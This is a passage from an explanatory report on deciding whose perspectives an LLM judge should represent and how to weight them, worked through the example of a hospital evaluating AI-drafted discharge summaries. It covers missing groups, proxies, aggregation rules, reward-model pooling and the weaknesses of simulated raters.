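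Smaller differences appear when everyone rates material from the same set. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* tested whether gender, age, politics and ethnicity affected ratings of five qualities. Seven of the 20 possible effects were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. Men rated the answers as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and people aged 51 to 60 found them 40.6 per cent less helpful than those aged 18 to 30. Models trained on the ratings of women, liberals or White people also scored between 3.4 and 5 percentage points better on toxicity or emotional awareness than models trained on the ratings of men, conservatives or Black people, respectively.

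Members of the same group still disagreed a good deal about toxicity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.33 to 0.44 within each group. A team that recruits only one person from each missing group, such as one older woman, will therefore learn little about any of those groups. Occhipinti and colleagues also warn against telling an LLM judge to answer as a member of a group instead of recruiting people from it.

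The hospital should check age and education first, since many of its patients are over 55 and they need to understand the summaries. It can compare its panel with its admissions records. If older patients are missing, it could offer paper forms, phone interviews or a visit before discharge instead of requiring everyone to use the same website.

### Distance from the system

People who are affected by an AI system but don't use it are left out, even when the effect on them is serious, because nobody has a routine reason to contact them. A developer can talk to users when, for example, they create an account or attend a training session, but it has no similar occasion to talk to a patient's brother whose illness is mentioned in the patient's record.

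Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, explain why this is hard to fix. They define secondary stakeholders as people who influence AI systems without a direct contract with one, such as volunteers who moderate an online forum whose posts become training data. They describe meaningful participation in three steps. A person must first know about the system, can then agree or refuse to take part, and only after that can have real influence over the result. Someone the developer never contacts can't take the first step, so they can't take the later ones either.

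The researchers interviewed 12 people, including AI developers, activists and people who supply or label data. One volunteer moderator, whom they call Sabrina, was also a researcher, so she knew that her community's posts were being used to train language models. She thought many of her fellow moderators hadn't considered this. She could refuse only by leaving the community. A paid annotator, Katie, was labelling photographs of border crossings when it occurred to her that someone might use the labels for a purpose she opposed. She stopped, and later became a campaigner for data workers.

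None of the 12 took part as a bystander like the brother, so the study is only indirect evidence about people in his position. But if people whose own work goes into a system know so little about it, someone merely mentioned in its data probably knows less. The number of possible stakeholders adds to the difficulty, and Ajmani and colleagues ask whether everyone becomes one once a system is open to the public.

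Some groups are left out because they lack power. *The Only Way is Ethics* (Ungless, Vitsakis et al., 2024) gives migrants as an example of people who have little influence over the design of a model that others use on them. An AI system that screens migrants' applications directly affects them, but the developer's customer is a government department. Ungless and colleagues advise developers to find such people before development starts, when those people can still object to the whole idea.

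The hospital can reach some distant groups easily, such as the ward nurse, who works upstairs and whose notes are used in the drafts. It could look for people in the brother's position in the visitors' café and ask which details about themselves they would want left out of a relative's summary. The hospital also needs a way for people it hasn't thought of to come forward, such as a public notice about the software with a phone number for objections.

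### People who can't take part

Young children and people with severe cognitive impairment can't sit on an ordinary panel, and neither can future people, animals or rivers. Before excluding a group, it helps to check whether a different method would let its members take part. A five-year-old can't use a rating scale, but a researcher can watch whether the child answers a question about a story or wanders off. Someone with dementia who couldn't follow a two-hour meeting may be able to say which of two pages is easier to read.

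An organisation can appoint a proxy to speak for those who still can't take part. The main argument for doing so is that they have interests even if they can't voice them. If a summary fails to mention that a patient with advanced dementia can't swallow tablets, the patient suffers whether or not anyone represented them. Public institutions have accepted similar reasoning. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, and a 2017 New Zealand law makes the Whanganui River a legal person with two human representatives.

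The main argument against proxies is that they misjudge what the people they represent want. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), a review of 16 studies, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that relatives and other surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 68 per cent of the time. Many of these surrogates knew the patient well, and the researchers could check their answers. Nobody can check what a proxy says on behalf of people who won't be born for a century, so proxies can easily present their own politics as those people's wishes.

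Proxies may also have interests of their own. An exhausted carer might prefer a summary that supports a move to a care home when the patient wants to go home. Unlike voters, the people represented can't dismiss a bad proxy. If the organisation appoints the proxy, it may well choose someone undemanding.

Under Coyne's distinction between evidence and authority, these objections are strong reasons not to give a proxy a deciding vote, but much weaker reasons to ignore what the proxy knows. A carer who has watched someone spit out tablets for a year has information that the hospital lacks. A sensible compromise is to let proxies see the drafts, raise objections and receive a written answer. A critic could reply that the hospital will just write polite refusals. A fixed rule, such as one that no summary may leave out a known swallowing problem, would better protect the most serious interests.

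How much a proxy can know depends on whom they represent. People who lost their mental capacity as adults may have left statements of their wishes, and their families remember how they lived. A vet can learn something about an animal's welfare from its behaviour and health. We can predict that future people will need clean water and readable medical records, but not what tone they will like in a chatbot. Philosophers disagree about whether a river has interests apart from those of the people and animals that depend on it. In practice, a river's representative often defends a standard, such as a limit on pollution, which an evaluator can apply without pretending to have the river's point of view.

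Discharge summaries need few of these proxies. Most future patients will want much the same from a summary as present patients do, so present patients can speak for them. The software's electricity use is a cost that the purchasing department can measure. A system that decides which dairy cows need treatment would be different, because the cows have the most at stake and both the farmer and the software company might save money by treating fewer of them.

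### When leaving a group out is reasonable

Kallina and colleagues accept that developers can rarely engage everyone a system affects. Teams usually justify leaving a group out by citing the cost of including it, its lack of expertise or its small stake. Any of these may be a good reason, but they are also convenient excuses, so a hospital needs some way to tell the difference.

A lack of expertise can justify leaving people out of a particular question. Most patients can't check a dose, for example, but they can show whether the instructions are clear. If a team leaves a group out of every question because its members aren't experts, the team has probably not thought about what the group knows.

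Anyone who objects that including a group costs too much should give a figure and name the cheapest adequate alternative. Translating an entire study into eight languages may be too expensive, but an hour with a telephone interpreter and two patients is affordable. The team should also ask whether it would accept the same argument about someone it needed. For example, a hospital would surely arrange a video call if the only family doctor willing to test the software had trouble logging in.

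Before deciding that a stake is trivial, the team should ask at least one person who has it, and consider the worst plausible case as well as the usual one. Most people wouldn't mind if a summary mentioned their high blood pressure as part of a relative's family history, but a man with psychosis might mind very much if it mentioned his condition and his employer didn't know about it.

Even a justified omission can cause problems when an evaluation is reused. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how well language models understand emotions, recruited only residents of Britain and the United States so that participants would have comparable English. That was reasonable for a controlled study, but it would be a serious gap if a company used the test to show that its chatbot understands the emotions of people everywhere. A team should therefore record the reason for each omission in the role list, where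 the next user of the evaluation will see it. Reading the reasons together may also reveal that the same group has been left out every time, for reasons that each looked acceptable alone.

The table applies this classification to the discharge summaries.

| Cause | Who is missed | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | A dialysis patient | A second random draw includes one | Draw more patients |
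| Commercial focus | Family carers | Everyone consulted uses the software, pays for it or checks its legal risks | Before approving the purchase, require evidence that carers helped to set its aims |
| Recruitment | Older patients, and those with little schooling or English | The panel is younger and better educated than the patients in the admissions records | Offer paper forms, phone interviews and interpreters |
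| Narrow choice of drafts | Patients who want the prognosis explained differently | Comments ask for things that none of the drafts contains | Show drafts that differ on purpose, and let raters reject them all |
| Distance | Relatives named in the record | Everyone on the panel already deals with the hospital about summaries | Interview visitors, and publish a way to object |
| Inability to take part | Patients with advanced dementia | The only source for their views is a doctor's guess | Adapt the method first, then appoint an independent proxy who is owed written answers |
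| Justified omission | Patients, when the question is whether a dose is safe | A written reason covers that question only | Review the reason whenever the judge gets a new use |

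## Choosing among the candidates and weighting them

The hospital has more candidates than it can easily consult. It got nine roles through referral, a few more from a language model, and several kinds of patient whom an ordinary invitation wouldn't reach from its search for missing groups. It has to decide which of them belong on the role list and how much each role's verdict counts, because a role can be on the list without ever changing a result.

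### Power, legitimacy and urgency

The best-known test comes from management research. In 1997, Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed three attributes to explain which stakeholders managers pay attention to: power, legitimacy and urgency. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to AI. It defines power as the ability to impose one's will on someone else, legitimacy as influence that even the people subject to it would consider justified, and urgency as how soon a claim needs an answer, either because time is short or because the relationship matters.

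The three attributes combine into seven classes. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Attributes | Class | Possible example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Dormant | A newspaper that has never written about the software |
| Legitimacy | Discretionary | A brother whose illness appears in a patient's record |
| Urgency | Demanding | A rival supplier's salesman who wants an answer by Friday |
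| Power and legitimacy | Dominant | The medical director |
| Power and urgency | Dangerous | A hacker demanding a ransom for patient records |
| Legitimacy and urgency | Dependent | A patient with limited English who goes home tonight with new tablets |
| All three | Definitive | A data protection authority that has set a deadline for changes |

According to the theory, managers give more attention to stakeholders who have more of the attributes. The medical director and the patient going home tonight have two each, so they should get equal attention. But the director can stop the project, while the patient can only complain, and the complaint form may be in English. People with a legitimate and urgent claim but no power are called "dependent" stakeholders because they need somebody else to press their claim. Mitchell, Agle and Wood give the example of Alaskan residents who had to rely on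 the state government and the courts after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989.

The theory describes what managers do, and a hospital that used it as a rule would give extra weight to people who can already get their way. Jauhar and colleagues try to avoid this when they decide who should take part at which stage of an AI project. They rank urgency first, expertise second and power last, and would give a powerful stakeholder priority only if that stakeholder also had urgency or expertise. They doubt that this order would survive in practice, since powerful stakeholders have more control over the process. The hospital should still record who has power, to know who could block the judge's introduction, but power shouldn't add to a role's weight in the scores.

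Jauhar and colleagues also use a fourth test, harm, from Gloria Miller's 2022 work. It considers how badly a project could damage a stakeholder's interests, and Miller's examples include injury, lost privacy, a lost job and a damaged reputation. For an AI system that helps diagnose cancer, doctors and data scientists easily pass the older tests because they have power and expertise. Jauhar and colleagues also include patients because a wrong diagnosis could kill them.

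The harm test matters most for people who don't know they have a stake. The brother can't make an urgent claim about a document he has never heard of, so the first three tests put him in one of the weakest classes, however much the disclosure might hurt him. The harm test counts him even if he hasn't complained. It is a poor test on its own, though, because it would miss someone like the interpreter, who faces little danger from a bad summary but knows a lot about why patients misunderstand one.

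All four tests involve judgement. Jauhar and colleagues admit that their classifications are subjective and that project managers usually have the authority to make them. The hospital could have two groups, one of staff and one of outsiders, classify the candidates separately and then discuss the roles on which they disagree.

### Does everyone affected belong on the list?

Political philosophers have a more demanding test, the all-affected principle. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) uses a version in which a person should have a say on a decision if and only if it affects their interests. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian, that what touches all must be approved by all. It also reports that Robert Dahl, the political scientist often credited with the modern version, thought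 it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. But Dahl soon saw a problem with it. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much.

In 2007, the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that the principle goes much further than that. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) sets out the reasoning, which also applies to a hospital. Suppose the hospital has money for either an LLM judge or more telephone interpreters in its clinics. Buying the judge would affect patients who receive summaries, while hiring the interpreters would affect clinic patients. If only the people actually affected were entitled to a say, no one could know who they were until the decision had been made.

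The obvious fix is to include everyone whom any of the options would affect. But the money could also have paid for a new boiler, a nurse's salary or a donation to a hospital in another country, and each possibility adds more people to include. Goodin accepted that, ideally, almost everyone on earth would have "a vote on virtually everything". Since that is impractical, he suggested looking for arrangements that come close.

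Lagerspetz replies that "close" has no clear meaning here. If a town can't consult all of humanity about a decision, consulting the whole country isn't necessarily the next best option, because the same objections may apply. People turned to the principle for help in drawing boundaries, but on Goodin's reading the ideal has no boundaries. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) objects to an earlier step in the argument and defends the version that counts only people who are actually affected.

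Goodin also argues that including too many people does no harm. If a decision affects 1,000 people and a million others vote on it at random, the random votes should cancel out and leave the 1,000 to decide. Lagerspetz objects that people with nothing at stake vote on prejudices, on trivial or mistaken interests, and on preferences about how other people should live, so their votes aren't random.

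The argument has a problem even if the million do vote at random. Their votes cancel out only on average, and the margin between the two sides has a standard deviation of 1,000 votes, which is the size of the whole affected group. If all 1,000 affected people agreed, they would still lose about 16 per cent of the time. If they split 600 to 400, the majority's option would lose about 42 per cent of the time. A hospital that added a large pool of online annotators to a small panel of patients would create the same problem, because the annotators' careless answers could outweigh the patients' careful ones.

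A narrower test gives a say to everyone who is subject to a decision, meaning bound or coerced by it. Lagerspetz illustrates this with the French revolutionary Olympe de Gouges, who argued that if women could go to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature. The test suits governments, which know in advance whom their laws bind, better than it suits the hospital. Staff who have to use the drafting software are subject to the hospital's decision, but the family doctor and the brother are not, although a bad summary could harm them both. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) notes that even this narrower test can extend the right to vote well beyond a country's borders.

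*Who Should Decide?* more usefully distinguishes having a say from having one's interests considered. A rejected suitor has a lot at stake in someone's decision to marry another person but has no right to vote on it, though a kind person will still consider the suitor's feelings. The chapter argues that no single principle settles who should decide, because the answer depends on what a practice is for and what the circumstances allow.

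This distinction makes the hospital's problem much smaller. When a panel supplies evidence, the hospital can choose people by what they know, and leaving out someone with nothing to add wrongs nobody. Goodin's argument is a problem only when the panel has authority, and even then the hospital can keep the panel's agenda short. In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, David Miller finds both the affected test and the subject test unsatisfactory, and says that we can't settle who decides without also settling which issues they decide and to whom the decisions apply. A panel that decides only how to word instructions needs patients, carers and interpreters. If it also decides what a summary may disclose about relatives, it needs people who can address disclosure.

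Limiting what a group may decide sometimes protects people better than giving them a vote. *Defining the demos* recommends asking what a group may do to others instead of enlarging the group until it includes them. The hospital could forbid summaries from naming a relative alongside a diagnosis. That rule would protect the brother better than giving him one of ten seats, since the doctors who want a full family history could outvote him.

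Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the all-affected principle that suits the hospital well. The principle can serve as a "tripwire" that calls for an investigation when a decision damages the important interests of people who have no influence over it. The hospital could list what protects each candidate, whether that is a score that counts, a fixed rule or a right to a written answer, and investigate any role that has no protection. It would need some threshold to avoid having too many cases to investigate. It could start with roles for which a bad draft might plausibly cause a medical error, a disclosure of private information or several hours of extra work.

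### Asking how things are and how they ought to be

The tests so far are for choosing who should join a project whose boundaries are already set. Werner Ulrich, a Swiss planning theorist, thought the boundaries themselves needed questioning. In the 1980s, he drew up 12 questions about what a plan takes into account and what it leaves out. They come in four groups of three, about motivation, power, knowledge and legitimacy. People answer each question twice, first for how things are and then for how they ought to be. The answers here are examples of what the hospital might write.

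| What the questions ask | How things are | How they ought to be |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation: who benefits, what the purpose is, and what counts as improvement | Management gets a number for comparing models, and improvement means a higher average | Patients and the people who look after them benefit, and improvement means fewer mistakes with medicines at home |
| Power: who decides, what they control, and what is outside their control | The medical director controls the rubric, and the supplier controls the model | The rubric can't change without the agreement of people outside the hospital |
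| Knowledge: who counts as an expert, what expertise the plan uses, and what is supposed to guarantee success | Doctors and engineers are the experts, and agreement with doctors is the guarantee | Pharmacists and interpreters are experts too, and tests with readers are part of the guarantee |
| Legitimacy: who speaks for people who are affected but not involved, how those people can challenge the planners' assumptions, and whose view of the world prevails | Nobody speaks for relatives, and a summary is a message between doctors | Someone independent speaks for relatives, and a summary is also a message to the patient |

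The gaps between the two columns are specific enough to argue about, and they affect which roles to include. A pharmacist is optional if improvement means a higher average from doctors, but nearly essential if it means fewer mistakes with medicines.

Ulrich wanted people without technical training to be able to use the questions to challenge experts. A carer who knows nothing about language models is still an engineer's equal on the question of whom a summary ought to benefit, because the engineer has no special knowledge of that. A weakness of the method is that a doctor and a carer may fill in the right-hand column differently, and the questions won't settle which of them is right. The questions are still worth spending an afternoon on before anyone proposes weights, because a dispute over whether the pharmacist should have 10 or 20 per cent may really be about what the summaries are for.

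### Giving more weight to those with more at stake

Jauhar and colleagues point out that equal weights, though they seem the natural starting point, are also a choice, and that developers make it in most projects. For an AI system that reads cancer scans, Jauhar and colleagues would give a doctor's vote more weight than an ethicist's.

Angell and Huseby argue that a person's weight in any decision should be proportional to how much the decision affects them relative to others. In their example, three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. If everyone has one vote, all three proposals fail two to one, and nobody gets what they care about most. All three pass if the person most affected by each proposal has more than half the weight in that vote.

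The hospital might face the same pattern. The pharmacist wants every stopped drug listed, the interpreter wants no abbreviations, and the carer wants a phone number for weekends. Each regards the other two requests as clutter. If their votes count equally, each request loses two to one, and the summary includes none of them. If the person a request affects most gets a weight of 3 and the other two get 1 each, all three requests pass. The hospital should therefore set weights separately for each quality it scores. A single weight for the pharmacist would be too low for the medicines list and too high for the tone of the letter.

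Angell and Huseby reject two rival rules. Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among all the decisions that affect them. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would adjust people's weights according to how well off they are from the viewpoint of social justice. Angell and Huseby object to the equal total because they think "one person, one vote" is persuasive mainly when people have roughly equal stakes. An equal total would also disadvantage someone like a dialysis patient, who might have to spread the same number of votes over six parts of a summary while a records clerk put them all on one.

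Proportional weights may have the awkward effect of giving more votes to people with more property, because they may have more interests at stake. Angell and Huseby answer that interests aren't measured in money, and that control over one's life matters more to people who have little of it. This answer brings them fairly close to the rule they reject, which also favours the badly off. In the hospital's case, the two rules would mostly give the same result, because patients with limited English have a lot at stake in a summary's wording and are already worse served than others.

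Measuring the stakes is harder. If the hospital asks people how much a decision affects them, they have a reason to exaggerate. Giving each person a fixed number of points helps, because using points on one request leaves fewer for the others. Records of past harm are better evidence where they exist. If pharmacists' incident reports show that most medication errors after discharge involve a stopped drug, the hospital can give that item extra weight without the pharmacist having to argue for it.

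### Two summaries and four rules

In this invented example, four roles score two versions of a summary out of 10. Version A is complete and dense, with the usual abbreviations. Version B is plainer and leaves out some detail.

| Role | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctor | 9 | 7 |
| Family doctor | 8 | 7 |
| Community pharmacist | 8 | 6 |
| Patients with limited English | 3 | 6 |

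The hospital needs an aggregation rule, which turns the four verdicts into one decision. Four common rules give these results:

| Rule | How it works | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average the scores | 7.0 | 6.5 | A |
| Worst-off | Compare the lowest scores | 3 | 6 | B |
| Majority | Count the roles that prefer each version | 3 | 1 | A |
| Borda | Give each version a point for every rival that a role ranks below it, then add the points | 3 | 1 | A |

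Without the patients' scores, the means would have been 8.3 and 6.7. Including the patients reduced A's lead from about 1.7 to 0.5 but didn't change the winner. The hospital could truthfully report that it had consulted patients with limited English, even though those patients would still receive the version they had scored 3.

The patients can win under the mean if they have enough weight. Let w be their share, with the rest divided equally among the other three roles. The weighted means are

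A: (1 − w) × 25/3 + 3w

B: (1 − w) × 20/3 + 6w

B is ahead when 3w is greater than (1 − w) × 5/3, which happens once w passes 5/14, or about 36 per cent. The hospital can therefore ask whether these patients have enough at stake in the wording of a summary to justify raising their weight from the 25 per cent they get under equal weights to more than a third.

Taking a mean assumes a point is worth the same to everyone. The pharmacist's two extra points for A may reflect a minute saved, while the patients' three fewer points may mean they can't tell which tablets to stop. The mean lets the first make up for the second. One advantage is that it uses all the scores, so a large benefit to several roles can outweigh a slight inconvenience to one.

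The worst-off rule lacks that merit. It would choose a summary that everyone scored 6 over one with scores of 10, 10, 10 and 5. It is also sensitive to error, because the decision can depend on one role's score, which may come from two tired raters. A role whose members never give more than 6 would have an outsized influence. The patients here gave B twice the score they gave A, so general harshness can't explain their 3.

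Majority voting ignores how strongly people feel. Patients with limited English also can't count on winning later votes, because dense clinical English will put them in the minority on one summary after another. Coyne suggests that where a majority group and a minority group have very different preferences, panels that supply evidence or hold authority may need extra weighting by group. A panel that only extends the designers' judgment probably doesn't need it.

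The Borda rule gives the same result as a majority vote when there are only two versions, but with more, adding weaker versions can change the winner. Suppose the supplier enters three light rewrites of B, each slightly worse than the last. The two doctors and the pharmacist rank A first, then B, then the rewrites. The patients rank B first, then the rewrites, then A. A gets four points from each of the first three roles and none from the patients, which makes 12. B gets three from each of those roles and four from the patients, which makes 13. B wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. A hospital that uses Borda should decide which drafts to compare before any supplier knows the rule.

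The hospital could avoid formulas and discuss the verdicts until it reaches a consensus. Jauhar and colleagues find that this also leaves a lot of power with project managers, who have to turn a mass of comments into a list of actions. Managers can keep all the comments and sort them by importance, or keep some and drop the rest. If they drop some, outsiders may never learn which. A formula at least leaves a record that others can use to recalculate the result.

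### What training on pooled comparisons does

Developers who train a reward model are using an aggregation rule, though they seldom say so. Suppose they pool everyone's comparisons, with every pair of outputs appearing equally often, and fit Bradley–Terry scores. At the best fit, each output's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Predicted wins rise with the score, so ranking outputs by score is the same as ranking them by wins. Wins in pairwise comparisons are Borda points, so training on these comparisons ranks the outputs as the Borda rule would, and the ranking can be manipulated with near-copies in the same way.

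Pooling also discards the strength of each preference. If the four roles contribute the same number of comparisons of A and B, A wins 75 per cent of them and scores about 1.1 higher. The scores would be the same whether the patients preferred B because A was dangerous to them or because A was dull.

Each role's weight then depends on how many comparisons it supplies. If only 5 per cent of the comparisons come from patients with limited English, A wins 95 per cent and its lead grows to about 2.9. B would come out ahead only if these patients supplied more than half of the comparisons, whereas under the weighted mean they needed only about 36 per cent of the weight. The hospital can correct for volume by counting each comparison in inverse proportion to the number its role supplied. This restores the intended weights but doesn't show how strongly people prefer one version. To learn that, the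 hospital has to collect scores or ask how much better the preferred version is.

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the worst-off rule during training. It groups annotators by their patterns of choices and trains a separate reward model for each group. It then adjusts the language model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. If the patients formed a group of their own, this method would favour B.

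The method has to find the group first, which is difficult if only a handful of its members are in the data. Someone also has to put the groups' scores on a common scale before comparing them. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score in the patients' reward model would leave all its predictions unchanged, but the patients would no longer look like the worst-served group. The choice of scale can therefore matter as much as an explicit set of weights.

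Pairwise calibration, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues proposed in 2025, doesn't need predefined groups. It trains several reward models to match the split among annotators, so if a quarter of the annotators prefer response B to response A, about a quarter of the models score B higher. This keeps the minority's view in the system, but the hospital would still need a rule for choosing which version a particular patient receives.

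### Vetoes and split roles

Giving every role a veto, out of concern about the patients' score of 3, could block many drafts. If each of nine roles would block 5 per cent of drafts, independently of the others, together they would block 37 per cent. When a draft is blocked, a doctor has to write the summary by hand, and the family doctor may receive it a day late. Universal vetoes would make this outcome more common, which may be worse for the patients they were meant to protect.

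A narrower veto avoids most of this. The hospital could list in advance the grounds on which each role may block a draft, and include only those the role is well placed to judge. A pharmacist could block a draft that omits a stopped drug, and patients could block an instruction that most test readers misunderstood. Other objections would only affect the score. The hospital could also require a minimum score from every role, say 5, and use the mean to choose among the drafts that meet it. Summary A would fail because patients gave it a 3, and B would win. If no draft met the minimum, a doctor would rewrite the best one. For roles with less at stake, a duty to review their objections may be enough. Fung and Gray count this as a weaker form of influence than a vote.

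The number of roles on the list also affects the result, and it is easier to manipulate than the weights because listing roles looks like mere description. The table shows the mean scores when every role has equal weight and the hospital splits one role into two that score the drafts identically.

| Role list | Patients' share of the weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original four roles | 25% | 7.0 | 6.5 |
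| Patients split into those who need an interpreter and those who read some English | 40% | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Hospital doctors split into senior and junior | 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |

Splitting the patients makes B the winner, and splitting the doctors increases A's lead. Neither change adds any information. Groups can be split unevenly without bad intentions, since people tend to draw fine distinctions among roles they know well. A list written by doctors may have separate entries for surgeons, physicians and anaesthetists but only one for patients.

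The usual remedy is to assign weight to each broad group first, then divide it among the roles within that group. If patients have 25 per cent in total, splitting them into two roles gives each role 12.5 per cent, and the means stay at 7.0 and 6.5. People can still dispute the choice of groups, but that involves fewer decisions to check. Identical copies don't affect the worst-off rule, because repeating a score doesn't change the lowest score.

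Splitting a group into separate roles sometimes adds information. The patients' score of 3 for summary A might be an average of 5 from those who read some English and 1 from those who read none, and a hospital that never separated them wouldn't see the 1. Before accepting a split, the hospital can ask people in both proposed roles to rate the same 30 drafts. If scores differ no more between the roles than within them, one entry is enough. If they differ more, the hospital should list the roles separately and divide the original weight between them, until someone shows that their combined stake is larger than the hospital first assumed.

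## Representing a perspective with people or with simulated raters

Once the hospital has weighted its roles, it needs scores from each. It can ask people in the role, or ask an advocate or expert to speak for them. It can train a model on ratings that people in the role have already given. It can also use a simulated rater, a language model told to judge as a person in that role would.

| Method | Cost and speed | What it can detect | How it fails |
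|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited members of the role | About an hour of each person's time, and days or weeks to arrange | Misunderstandings and objections nobody predicted | The group is too small, or the people who most need asking don't come |
| Advocate or expert proxy | A few hours of professional time | Factual errors, and patterns across many cases | The proxy's assumptions take the place of the group's |
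| Model trained on past ratings | A stock of ratings first, then seconds per draft | Faults like those people marked before | New kinds of draft, and people who never rated anything |
| Simulated rater | Seconds and usually a few cents per draft | Obvious problems for real people to check | Stereotypes, and too little disagreement |

### Asking people, or people who know them

Recruiting the right people can be fairly simple. Bass, Bodimeade and Choudhury (2025), in *A quality improvement project of patient perception of AI-generated discharge summaries*, asked parents of children having their tonsils out to rate four discharge letters, two by ChatGPT and two by doctors, without telling them which was which. The 47 parents who replied found the ChatGPT letters easier to read and thought they contained better medical information. Parents know what they find easy to read, so their ratings are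 good evidence of that, but their ratings of the medical information show only how informative the letters seemed, not whether they were correct.

The main drawback of using people is the time they spend rating. In *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models*, the 21 raters without medical training took a median of 64.5 minutes each. At that pace, 60 patients would spend about 65 hours in total rating for the hospital.

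A cheaper online panel may not include the people the hospital needs. In *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) paid 99 people four US dollars each to read discharge summaries and imagine they were the patient. None had to read a summary while ill and frightened, only one was 65 or older, and only three went to an emergency department at least once a month.

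Experts are the right people to ask about their own role. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons rated AI-written summaries of hospital stays, and 35 of their 150 ratings for correctness were 1 or 2, mostly because the surgeons thought some dates were wrong. Few patients would have noticed those dates. But researchers also use experts to speak for patients. *Improving Patient Communication by Simplifying AI-Generated Dental Radiology Reports With ChatGPT* lists several studies in which only professionals rated AI-written text meant for patients. An expert who has met hundreds of patients knows which mistakes recur, but can no longer read a summary as a beginner does.

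### Learning from ratings people have already given

If people in a role have rated enough outputs, a model can learn to predict how they would rate new ones. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained such a model in *Jury Learning* to predict how each annotator in a dataset of online comments would rate a comment nobody had rated. The person running the system decides how many seats on a jury go to each group. The software fills the seats at random from the annotators in those groups, predicts each juror's rating and takes the average. It repeats this process many times and reports the median of the averages.

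The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging whether comments were toxic. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people implied by the dataset, which changed 14 per cent of the verdicts. The model's predictions of individual annotators' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on pooled ratings.

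Jury learning makes the weights visible and easy to change, and it models individuals, so it can represent disagreement within a group. But a jury can only include people whose ratings are in the data. If no interpreter has ever rated a summary, the hospital can't include interpreters on the jury.

A newer approach needs far fewer ratings. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) collected 3,109 expert scores for 307 AI-written product ideas, on six qualities such as technical validity and market size. Although the experts shared a rubric, they often agreed only about as much as chance would predict (a Krippendorff's alpha close to zero). The researchers compared three LLM judges, one of which had only the rubric. They also gave an aggregate judge up to nine ideas with scores from other experts, and a personalized judge up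 to nine scored by the expert it was meant to match.

The rubric-only judge's agreement with the experts was close to zero for many qualities, so the rubric alone didn't establish what a score of 3 meant. The fitted judge usually came closest to the experts' scores. In one case, an expert gave an idea 2 out of 5 for innovation because similar products existed. The fitted judge also gave it a 2, while the aggregate judge gave it a 4.

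Learning how strict each expert is explains only part of the advantage. The researchers also measured what share of the ideas in each expert's top half were in the judge's top half, which doesn't depend on strictness. The fitted judge did better than the aggregate judge on four of the six qualities, including market size (67 per cent against 49), but worse on innovation (56 against 68). The fitted judge's results ranged from 56 to 67 per cent, and choosing at random would give about 50. A hospital that has a few scores from each of several pharmacists should therefore fit a judge to each pharmacist and then combine the verdicts, but it shouldn't expect these judges to settle close cases.

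### When a model plays the part

A simulated rater needs no ratings, which makes it attractive for the roles the hospital knows least about. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) present the best-known evidence against this use in *Large language models that replace human participants*. They compared written answers from 3,200 Americans with answers from four language models told to speak as a member of one of 16 groups, defined by race, gender, age or disability. For each group, they collected answers from members and from outsiders imitating them.

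The models often sounded more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members. One model, asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, apologised for being unable to "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". On a question about life in America, the models' answers as a person with impaired vision were significantly closer to those of outsiders than to those of people with impaired vision in 18 of 24 comparisons. The researchers call this misportrayal and suggest it happens because online text seldom records who wrote it, so much of the text from which a model learns what follows the words "blind person" is by sighted people.

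They also found that simulated members of a group differ from one another less than real members do, a problem called flattening. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 typically covered only three of five possible positions. Training rewards a model for predicting the most likely text, which favours common views over rare ones. Raising the setting that controls randomness made GPT-4 incoherent before its answers became as varied as people's. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" made the answers more like those of real members in most cases, but differences remained.

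These tests ran in 2023, on models that are now old. They also found almost no misportrayal when the models judged whether a message was toxic, the task closest to an evaluator's work. Newer research by Occhipinti and colleagues is less reassuring about such judgments. Their 23 open-weight judges leaned towards White and college-educated annotators when given no role. Telling the judges which group to represent moved the instruction-tuned ones further from Black annotators. The effect was largest for offensive comments, where similarity fell by 0.074, equivalent to moving about 30 per cent of the ratings one step further away.

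The direction of the errors suggests stereotyping. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but prompting the judges to answer as a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone else's, yet prompting a judge to answer as a woman raised its ratings by 0.039. Larger models were no better at adopting a role. Base models moved closer to every group, so the errors may come from instruction tuning.

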